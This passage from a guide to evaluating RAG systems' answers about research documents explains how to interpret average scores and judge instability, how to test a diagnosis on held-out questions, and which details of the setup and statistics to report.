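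An average score may not describe any individual answer. An average completeness of 0.50 may mean that every answer covers half of the facts, or that half of the answers are complete and the rest are refusals. These problems need different fixes, so it helps to read a few of the lowest-scoring answers before changing the system.

The pattern may also come from an unstable judge. Murugaraj and colleagues rerun a measure with several judge models and temperatures, then subtract the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 1. If three settings score an answer's completeness at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.6, and a person should check the answer. Close agreement would show only that the score is stable.

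An untested diagnosis is a guess, so the developer should test it by changing one thing, rerunning the same practice questions, and looking at the paired differences for every quality. Checking every quality matters because a prompt that asks for more detail may raise completeness and lower faithfulness. The final comparison needs questions that the developer did not use for this tuning.

### What to report

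The International Network's guide advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the system and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. For RAG answers about research documents, others will need the following to interpret the scores:

- the number, type and dates of the documents, and how the software split them
- the number of questions, who or what wrote them, how many papers they came from, how many were unanswerable, and which ones the developers used for tuning
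- each system's retriever and generator, with versions, prompts, settings, word limit, date and number of runs
- the definition of each quality, the text that the judge compared with the answer, and any weights or minimums
- the order of averaging, since the average F1 of Answers A and B is 0.51 but the F1 of their average precision and recall is 0.53
- the exact version of the judge model, its prompt, and how well it matched people on a sample of these answers
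- the number of raters, their knowledge of the field, what they saw, and their agreement before discussion, with the name of the coefficient
- the treatment of ties, refusals, hedges and failed runs, with a count of each
- the paired difference for each quality with its interval, whether the bootstrap drew questions or papers, and how many comparisons the evaluator made.

A fair statement of the result for the ten questions above would be: "System Y's vital recall was 0.175 higher than System X's (0.675 against 0.500) on ten questions from five papers, in one run each. Resampling whole papers gave a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.33, which is probably too narrow because there were only five papers. System Y did worse on both questions about paper 5."
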